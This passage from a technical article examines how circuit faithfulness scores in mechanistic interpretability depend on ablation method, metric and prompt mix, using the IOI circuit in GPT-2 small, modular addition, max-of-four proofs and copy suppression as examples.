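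Computers round extremely small probabilities down to zero, and a single such zero can make the divergence infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this happened with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and they used differences in logits or probabilities for their main results instead.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

For the plain ratio and the normalised score, 1 means that the circuit's average on D equals the model's, though the two may differ on individual prompts. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. This happens when the omitted parts, taken together, work against the right answer, as GPT-2 small's negative name movers do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which finds circuits of neurons for prompts in the style of simple children's stories, gives the same explanation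 for its scores above 1. Its 20-neuron circuits average 1.01.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies how models read sentences with ambiguous openings, reports a much larger score of 3.48 for one circuit. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit's preference was around three and a half times as strong as the full model's.

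Whether such a score is good depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that people use "faithfulness" for two aims. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, so higher is better. The other is to find everything that affects the answer, including components that make it worse, so 1 is best. They therefore define two metrics, both based on the normalised scores of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used both, recommends CMD for anyone trying to explain the model's full algorithm.

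These two measures can give quite different impressions of the same circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found circuits that Gemma-2 2B uses for difficult multiple-choice science questions. The CPR was 1.00, which looks perfect, but the CMD was 0.05. Circuits of some sizes must have overshot the model while others fell short, and these errors cancelled out in the CPR.

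If the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one, a negative plain ratio means that the circuit ranks the wrong answer higher. A negative normalised score means only that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. Suppose the model scores 4, the empty circuit 1, and some other circuit 0.5. That circuit still ranks the right answer higher and has a plain ratio of 0.125, but its normalised score is −0.17.

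### What ablation leaves in place

All four scores depend on what researchers substitute for the ablated activations. Replacing activations with their average over a reference distribution removes whatever varies across that distribution and keeps whatever is constant. The reference distribution therefore determines how much of the task the circuit must perform without help from the rest of the model.

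Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names to remove the information that identifies the indirect object while keeping the grammar. They averaged each template separately, because a token position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another. The averaged activations therefore already supply the expectation of a name, so the circuit's score is no evidence about why GPT-2 small continues with a name rather than "the". Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism for choosing between names.

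The 87% score also depends on the MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads to measure it and left every MLP layer running. When they switched off all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The score therefore describes the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers' role in the task for later work.

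Hanna and colleagues use a different reference for IOI. They change only the second "John", for example to "Sally", so the altered sentence still contains Mary and John in their original places and the model finds the two about equally likely. The substitute activations still carry both names but not the information about which one is repeated, so the circuit has to supply that information. If the reference uses three unrelated names instead, the circuit must also bring "Mary" to the output, since the ablated heads no longer carry that name. A circuit might do well on one test and badly on the other, although both are called IOI. Mueller and colleagues say that the altered input "defines the task to a large extent".

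Marks and colleagues take their averages from D itself. They study how Pythia-70M, a still smaller language model, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Since D supplies both the prompts and the averages, changing it affects the circuit's score in two ways. They score only the part of each circuit from layer 2 onwards. Components in earlier layers mostly handle particular words, and the test prompts use different words from the prompts used to find the circuits, so Marks and colleagues saw no reason to expect the early part to carry over. This is sensible for comparing methods, but the score leaves out the part of the circuit most closely tied to the dataset's vocabulary.

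### The same heads under three ablations

Zhang and colleagues scored the hand-found IOI circuit again in September 2026. They kept the 26 heads, the logit difference as the metric and sentences from the fifteen templates, and used the normalised score. Only the substitute activations changed from one test to the next:

- With averages over sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit scored 0.956.
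- With activations from a single sentence of that kind (resampling), it scored 0.644.
- With learned constants, it scored 0.906. Here an optimiser picks one fixed value for each omitted component, adjusting all of them together until the KL divergence between circuit and model is as small as possible.

Researchers often look for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, as Hanna and colleagues did. The IOI circuit meets that standard when activations outside the circuit are replaced with averages or learned constants, but not when they are replaced with resampled activations.

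The score is probably low because resampling adds information as well as removing it. Each ablated head now carries a signal about some other sentence, with its own names and often its own place and object, and this signal can interfere with the heads in the circuit. Averaging activations across sentences cancels most of this signal.

The learned constants did worse than plain averages, which is more surprising because the optimiser set them to make the circuit resemble the model. One possible reason is that the optimiser was matching the whole output distribution, while the score depends on only two names. Another is that each constant is used at every token position in every template, while the averages vary by position and template and so retain more of the grammar.

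Even the two results that use averages differ, at 87% in 2022 and 95.6% in 2026. Normalisation can't explain much of this gap. To turn 3.10 and 3.56 into a normalised score of 0.956, the empty circuit would need a logit difference of about −6.9. That would favour the wrong name almost twice as strongly as the full model favours the right one, and averaging over unrelated names gives no reason to expect this. The gap probably comes from details such as which sentences went into the averages.

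The same study's results for automated methods show that the choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. Of these methods, ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) searches for a circuit by removing edges one at a time. EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by training an adjustable gate on each.

| IOI circuit | Size | Averages | Resampling | Learned constants |
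|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuits match the model's average almost exactly with resampling, but with averages they are further from it than any other circuit in the table. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues used resampling to choose which sizes of Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits to report, so those circuits had already passed a resampling test.

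Resampling is sometimes the easier test. When the task was completing a Python function's documentation, one ACDC circuit scored 0.729 with averages and 0.918 with resampling. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activations from other inputs than with averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. No fixed correction converts a score under one ablation into a score under another.

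### Earlier evidence of instability

Miller and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024. They broke an ablation down into six choices, including whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular edges, and whether to do so at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

They then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

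- Ablating single edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averages (for single edges, the difference was not statistically significant).
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that belong to the circuit.
- Averages over more reference sentences gave higher scores.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") scored higher than those that mention it second.

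Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, they should test those edges at those positions. Miller and colleagues regard this as the best match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but the circuit's median score in this test was well above 100%. For most other choices, Miller and colleagues found no clearly correct option.

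Researchers use these scores to decide what belongs in a circuit, as well as to evaluate the finished one. Miller and colleagues argue that if a test had given results above 100% or below 0%, Wang and colleagues would have been less confident and might have chosen a different set of edges. The published IOI circuit therefore depends partly on the ablation that Wang and colleagues used to look for it.

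### The mix of prompts

Even when the ablation and the metric are fixed, the score depends on how many prompts of each kind D contains. Suppose D has two types of prompt. On type A, the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3.9. On type B, the model's is 1 and the circuit's is 0.2. The empty circuit's logit difference is 0 on both, so the plain ratio and the normalised score are the same.

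With 90% type A and 10% type B, the model averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and the circuit averages 0.9 × 3.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.53. The score is 3.53 ÷ 3.7, or 0.95. Other mixes give other scores:

| Share of type A | Model's average | Circuit's average | Ratio of the averages | Average of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 3.53 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
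| 0% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row. If type A makes up a share p of the prompts, the score is (0.2 + 3.7p) ÷ (1 + 3p), which ranges from 0.20 to 0.975. A mix with about 62% type A gives 0.87, the same as the IOI circuit's well-known score. So a score of 0.87 could come from a circuit that loses a little of the model's preference on every prompt, or from one that loses most of it on more than a third of the prompts.

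The last column of the table gives the average of the ratios computed separately for each prompt. Wu and colleagues explain that the ratio of the averages is a weighted average of these individual ratios, with each prompt weighted in proportion to the model's own score on it. In the 50/50 mix, type A prompts make up half of the prompts but receive 80% of the weight, because the model's preference on them is four times as strong.

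Wu and colleagues argue for the ratio of the averages, which Wang and colleagues also used. When the model has almost no preference on a prompt, dividing by its score can produce a huge number even if the circuit is only slightly off, and a few such prompts can dominate the average of the per-prompt ratios. Methods for finding circuits also usually add up an edge's effects over all prompts, so the ratio of the averages measures roughly what those methods are designed to preserve. This argument is good where the model's score is close to zero, but weaker for prompts like type B, where the model favours the right answer by odds of 2.7 to 1 and the circuit by only 1.2 to 1. The ratio of the averages gives this real loss little weight because the model's preference is weaker on those prompts.

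Either calculation can give the higher score. In the example, averaging the individual ratios lowers the score because the circuit does worse where the model's preference is weak. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios raises the score substantially.

The IOI dataset is also a mixture of sentences, drawn from fifteen templates in two name orders. The circuit scores higher when the repeated name comes first, so the figure would have been above 87% if the dataset had more of those sentences and below 87% if it had fewer. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, so the proportions aren't an estimate of how often each construction occurs in ordinary text. The correct proportions depend on which text the claim is about, so that has to be specified first.

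### What a score licenses

A faithfulness score supports a claim about a specific dataset, ablation, reference distribution, and metric. The lowest of Zhang and colleagues' three results, for example, supports roughly the claim that, on sentences from the fifteen IOI templates, the 26 heads cover 64% of the distance in average logit difference between the fully ablated model and GPT-2 small when the output of every other head is taken from a sentence with three unrelated names. This is compatible with the 87% from 2022 and the 95.6% from 2026 because each figure supports a different claim. "The IOI circuit is 87% faithful" can't be checked because it omits the dataset, ablation, reference distribution, and metric.

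A benchmark can settle these choices for everyone. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes the altered version of every prompt, so scores are comparable and a higher one reflects a better method, not an easier test. Its private IOI test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which rules out circuits that depend on particular names. But a score still doesn't describe the circuit's performance on the task in general, because it depends on which sentences the designers included and in what proportions. Someone who knows only that a circuit scored 0.95 on the 90/10 mix can't tell that it scores 0.20 on type B without testing type B separately.

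## Averages that hide individual inputs

In the mix of type A and type B prompts, the circuit's failure on type B lowered the average, but some failures don't. If a circuit overshoots the model on some prompts and undershoots it on others, the errors can cancel and give a perfect score even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt.

### Errors that cancel

Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen with causal scrubbing. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts of the model add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also gives 10, so it seems to explain everything.

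In this version, the hypothesis gives the correct total on every input. If the other parts instead add 6 on half of the inputs and nothing on the rest, the model's total is 13 on one half and 7 on the other, which still averages 10. The hypothesis gives 10 everywhere, so its average is correct even though it is off by 3 on every input.

Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation to be common, because the helpful and harmful omissions would have to match in size by luck. A researcher can still produce it without luck by adding helpful components until the score reaches its target. Chan and colleagues also think the problem is unlikely when the metric is the loss on the model's own training data, since training should remove components that only do harm there. That argument doesn't apply to IOI. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example of heads that may suppress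 a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. Such heads can only lower the score on a dataset where the rule always applies.

A false hypothesis can also pass because scrubbing happens to correct some of the model's mistakes. Suppose each input is a list of four numbers, and the last is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the sum of the list, but the model outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. According to the hypothesis, which is false, the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing may therefore take that number from another input:

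- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes it exactly right.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The scrubbed model's average error is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 2, the same as the model's, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Squaring the errors before averaging would reveal the difference, because the model's average would be 4 and the scrubbed model's would be 6. Comparing the two models' errors on each input before averaging would also reveal it.

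Gains on some inputs can offset damage on others only because the model makes mistakes. If its loss were zero on every input, no swap could lower it.

Noise can hide a hypothesis's errors in a similar way. Suppose the model's output includes a random term that hurts its performance. Researchers can rewrite that term as the sum of two equal halves without changing the model. If their hypothesis treats both halves as unimportant, scrubbing may draw each from a different input. The two halves then partly cancel, so their sum has half the variance of the original term. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes the scrubbed model perform better than it should, which can offset the performance lost when the hypothesis leaves out a useful component.

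### Agreement on the model's mistakes

A wrong explanation may go unnoticed on prompts the model gets wrong, so it makes sense to test circuits on those prompts separately. Zhang and colleagues did this in the same study that scored the IOI circuit under three ablations. For each prompt, they fixed a list of possible answers, which for IOI is the two names. They took the answer on the list with the highest logit as the model's choice, and did the same for the circuit. They then counted how often the two choices matched, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one counts as disagreeing with the model.

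GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others. With averages as the substitute activations, the circuits agreed with the model as follows. (The last two columns compare mistakes with right answers on which the model's preference was about equally strong.)

| IOI circuit | Right answers | Mistakes | Right answers, matched | Mistakes, matched |
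|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The hand-found circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on almost 99% of all sentences, because the model rarely makes mistakes. On the sentences the model gets wrong, the circuit picks the right name about 85% of the time, so it reproduces only about 15% of the model's mistakes. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of them, which is more than any circuit in the table does. These circuits do the task better than the model does, which is a flaw because they are meant to explain the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

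All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, measured by KL divergence, rather than circuits that gave the right answers. However, the model made mistakes on only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used in the search, so a circuit could match it well on average without reproducing those mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rarity of mistakes explained the gap. When they repeated the ACDC search with mistakes given half the total weight, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over the 100,000 sentences, that would mean matching about 245 more mistakes but about 7,600 fewer right answers. They also looked at difficult science questions, 38% of which Gemma-2 2B gets wrong in the data used for the search. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of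 the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap.

Another possible explanation is that the model makes its mistakes when it barely prefers one answer, so the disturbance from any ablation could flip its choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a right answer that the model preferred by nearly the same margin (within 0.1 logits). For IOI, they found partners for 805 of the 884 mistakes. The gap for the hand-found circuit narrowed only from 84 to 80 percentage points. EAP-IG's gap narrowed more, from 57 to 40 points, because its circuit did lose many right answers with small margins.

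On the science questions, small margins explain more of the gap between right answers and mistakes. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of mistakes, but only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were comparable to those of the mistakes. Gemma-2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several circuit sizes on an easier set of questions. Circuits often miss the model's mistakes, but one EAP-IG circuit for documenting Python functions matched slightly more of the mistakes than of the right answers.

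However, a gap can also shrink because a circuit performs worse. On the Python task, switching from averages to resampling shrank the hand-found circuit's gap from 41 to 8 points, mostly because its agreement on right answers dropped from 77% to 47%.

### Restoring the missing heads

A few hundred mistakes in 100,000 sentences may be noise. Redwood Research chose to explain averages partly to avoid having to explain noise. If GPT-2 small's mistakes have no common cause, a circuit that doesn't account for them may leave out nothing of interest.

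Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching for omitted heads that would bring the mistakes back. Each addition restored one head's output at one token position, and the search penalised additions that lost too many right answers. The final version had 63 additions, compared with 26 heads in the original circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On another 5,200 sentences, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point they had meant to allow.

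The larger circuit matched 137 more mistakes but 106 fewer right answers. Overall agreement therefore improved by just 31 sentences in 26,000, so anyone looking only at that figure would hardly notice the change.

Adding heads of any kind helps a little. Random additions with the same structure matched between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, with a median of 29%. Raising the logit of the repeated name, by an amount that lost about as many right answers, matched 20%. Both are far below 75%, so the search found heads that matter for these particular mistakes.

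Many of the mistakes also follow the same path through the model. GPT-2 small makes one of them when it completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". In the larger circuit, restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, to the S-inhibition heads. This changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues put only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 sentences.

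Replacing what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", while leaving the rest of the sentence alone, restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the S-inhibition heads at their earlier output undid 68 of those corrections, so a large part of the object's influence passes through these heads. In a smaller group of 35 sentences, restored first-layer heads had changed the representation of the correct name enough to produce the mistake.

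The three-step account of IOI gives the object no role, since finding the names and removing the repeated one should work the same for a bone and a snack. These mistakes, at least, are not just noise, and they reveal an influence on the choice of name that the 0.956 average gave no reason to suspect. The evidence comes from one circuit and from mistakes that the search recovered, so other mistakes may have other causes.

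### The worst inputs in the dataset

Splitting prompts by whether the model is right only works when each prompt has a right answer. A more general approach is to run the circuit and the model on many prompts and look at those where their outputs differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this approach to the published circuits for IOI, Python documentation and year completion (the "greater-than" task).

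They drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 altered prompts for each task and paired every prompt with every altered one. For each of the million pairs, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, resampling activations from the altered prompt. The last column below comes from a separate test with altered prompts closer to the originals, which for IOI, for example, meant keeping the same place and object.

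| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean with closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI pair uses the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them". The sentence comes from the task's own dataset and doesn't look difficult.

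The substitute activations caused some of the bad results. They came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, where "them" is a natural continuation. "Them" is the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs. The pattern is clearer for Python. Seven of the ten worst pairs there share one altered prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answers "file" even though the original prompt doesn't contain it. A bad result on a pair can therefore depend as much on the altered prompt as on the original one.

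uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairing. If the IOI mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object, then changing them in the ablated parts shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the claim as Wang and colleagues described it, though it is harsher than the test their circuit was built to pass. The gentler pairing doesn't remove the problem anyway. It cuts the IOI mean by almost nine-tenths, but the worst pair is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst cases, the circuit confidently repeats the subject's name or uses a name from the altered sentence.

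The changed answers are better evidence of failure than the reported divergences, which are harder to interpret. A divergence above 13 should mean that the circuit gives the model's answer almost no probability, but in two of the ten worst IOI pairs the circuit's top answer is still the right name.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active for romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the dataset has only eight objects. But four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four pairs all involve a basketball, so the list itself is weak support for anything specific to romance. The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues are stronger evidence that the object matters, but they don't identify which feature of it does.

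The greater-than circuit does much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer is the same as the model's. Most of the worst pairs combine a late starting year, such as 1694, with an altered prompt ending in 01. Few two-digit endings are possible after 94 and nearly all are possible after 01, so interference from the altered prompt should do the most damage in these pairs.

The method can also bound how often a circuit does badly without testing every possible prompt. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence, the value that only one pair in a hundred exceeds. They can sort the divergences from 1,049 independent samples and take the value just above 99.5% of the way up the list. This value is too low only if an unusually large share of the samples fell below the true 99th percentile. Each sample has a 99% chance of falling below it, so by the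 binomial distribution, the bound fails with a probability of at most 5%.

The million pairs in the main experiment are not a million independent samples, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 altered prompts. Treating them as 1,000 samples gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. This kind of calculation can't bound the worst case, and the result applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample.

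### When a bad score comes from a small effect

Wu and colleagues argue that much of the variation between individual prompts is harmless. Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit with a good average score can still score terribly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens because a circuit chosen for its average doesn't suit every prompt. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that other prompts couldn't influence it, and the scores still varied enormously.

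Unfaithfulness here is the distance of the normalised score from 1. That score is the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect on the same prompt, where an effect is the change in preference for the right answer between the altered prompt and the original. If the two effects differ by 0.02 and the model's effect is 0.4, unfaithfulness is 0.05, which is excellent. If the model's effect is 0.001, the same difference gives an unfaithfulness of 20.

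For one kind of subject-verb sentence in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness scores, but one reached about 20. That prompt's score also got worse as its circuit grew, from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 at a larger size. Prompts with smaller model effects tended to have worse unfaithfulness scores but smaller raw gaps between circuit and model. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. This is good evidence that the extreme scores come mainly from dividing by a small model effect.

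Division doesn't fully explain the bad scores. The model's most important edges contribute much more on prompts where its effect is large than on prompts where it is weak, while the minor edges contribute about the same on both. A circuit with a fixed number of edges keeps mostly the important ones, so it captures a smaller share of a weak effect. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. It makes the bad scores less alarming, but it also means the omitted edges matter more, relative to the rest, on prompts with weak effects.

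The argument accounts for the most extreme per-prompt ratios and is a good reason to check the raw gap before calling a circuit broken. It doesn't apply to the divergences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured, because computing KL divergence does not involve dividing by a small model effect. Interference from altered prompts is a separate problem. The argument also doesn't address cancellation, where the raw errors offset one another.

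Measuring agreement on mistakes doesn't involve dividing by the model's effect either, but weak preferences can still matter, because a small raw difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer when the model barely prefers it. This may explain most of the gap in agreement between right answers and mistakes for Llama-3.1 8B on the science questions, since that gap disappeared once the margins matched. Weak preferences can't be the main reason for the IOI result, because at the same margins the hand-found circuit matched 94.9% of GPT-2 small's right answers and only 14.8% of its mistakes.

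## What a claim about the general mechanism says

GPT-2 small's mistakes show that the three-step account of IOI is incomplete even for sentences from the fifteen templates. A general mechanism claim is harder to support because it covers sentences that the templates can't produce and concerns how the model reaches its answer, not just which answer it gives. These are separate claims, but people often make both at once when they say that a circuit "does" a task.

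### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | For the IOI circuit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on D | On sentences from the fifteen templates, the 26 heads recover 87% of the average logit difference, with all other heads set to their averages | The same test on fresh sentences from the templates gives a clearly different figure |
| Algorithm on D | On those sentences, the heads find the names, remove the repeated one and output the one left | A change to a template sentence has an effect that the algorithm rules out |
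| Algorithm on the whole task | The heads do this on every sentence that calls for an indirect object it has already named | One such sentence, from any source, that the model handles in another way |
| Fixed role | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to in any text where it is active | Any text where the head is active and does something else |

A score on D doesn't determine which algorithm the model uses, since many algorithms would produce the same names. There is already some reason to doubt the algorithm claim for IOI, because the object can affect which name the model picks, and none of the three steps involves the object. Most people would then allow for exceptions, for instance by saying the claim holds "on about 99% of these sentences". That is reasonable, but the 99% depends on the mix of sentences in D.

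A wrong answer from the model can be consistent with the claim about the whole task. For example, the algorithm would produce a wrong answer when an extra sentence repeats Mary's name. But GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in most of these sentences. This counts against the claim because something other than the three steps must be producing that result.

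The role claim covers the widest range of text, including text unrelated to the task, but it concerns a single component. It could be true of all 26 heads while the claim about the whole task was false, if the model relied on other heads for some sentences. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

### Modular addition: the dataset is the whole task

For a few small networks, researchers can test every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the team trained it on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest.

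The network turns each number into an angle, as if placing it on a clock face with 113 positions. It does this at five different speeds, or frequencies. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and the MLP layer then add the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With one frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, which is too close for a confident choice. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five frequencies. These have different runners-up, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

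Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits across all pairs of numbers and all possible answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP layer's output that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

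For modular addition, the algorithm claim on D is the same as the claim about the whole task, because D contains every instance of the task. The role claim adds nothing either, since the network has no other task in which a component could behave differently. Redwood Research lists an earlier analysis of this kind of network as an explanation of low loss on the validation data. That wording narrows a result about IOI a great deal, but it barely narrows one about modular addition, because the training and held-out pairs together make up the entire task.

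The explanation is still approximate. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency, and the other 79 follow it less well. The algorithm also leaves out 5% of the variance in the logits, which is still part of the network's output. Removing that 5% improves performance, so the algorithm is a cleaned-up version of what the network does. Testing every input makes D cover the whole task, but the description can still differ from the computation it describes.

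A claim about the general mechanism also applies to only one trained network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses whether a mechanism found in one model exists in others, which is a separate question from whether one model uses the mechanism on all inputs. Hu and colleagues warn against treating a model's mechanism as evidence of how something outside the model works, such as a biological system. They recommend using the mechanism to suggest hypotheses that scientists in the relevant field then test.

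### Proofs that cover every input

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to replace it with proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The team trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

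Each network has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head attends far more to larger numbers (each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to. To turn this account into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would most harm its performance, where an ordinary ablation would use averages or resampled values. If the network would still give the correct answer with those values, it also does so on the real input.

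| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The division of the network into separate paths | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic (a typical one) | The whole account of the head | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of each number's contribution. It therefore only has to check simplified sequences with at most three different numbers, because if the network is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

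Brute force gives the best guarantee but doesn't explain how the network works. A statement about performance on every possible input can therefore be entirely general without being a claim about mechanism. The sub-cubic proof gives a weaker guarantee, but one that depends on the account of the head. If that account were badly wrong, the guarantee would still be true but much weaker, because more of the network would fall under the worst-case assumption. The 70.2% therefore measures how much the account can support without relying on the parts it leaves out. It doesn't mean that the head works differently on the other 29.8% of sequences.

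The analysis also found that the copying step is reliable for numbers from about 7 upwards but less reliable below that. An average would hide this exception because only 2,401 sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers below 7. It is therefore doubtful that "the head copies the largest number" holds for every input, but it is a good general claim if it states the exception.

Gross and colleagues don't yet have a way to do this for language models. When they approximated each of the weight matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, even though the real errors were small. More layers would probably make this worse. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the small errors in a real network don't accumulate.

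### One head on ordinary web text

Researchers can't list every English sentence or prove anything about all of them, but they can test a component on text that they didn't design around a task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, this head is one of the two negative name movers, which, strangely, lower the logit of the correct name.

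McDougall and colleagues argue that head 10.7 performs copy suppression, a sensible behaviour that looks strange on IOI. When the model is about to predict a word already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it.

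They first looked at the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of prompts. They simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also checked what the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of tokens the strongest match was that same token. Both tests used ideal conditions, with one token's information at a time, and real text is messier.

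They then ran the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression:

1. At each position, they kept what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
2. From what was left, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head was reading from.

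The share of the head's effect that this preserves is

1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression left ÷ KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

with both divergences averaged over the web text. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, it was 88.1%.

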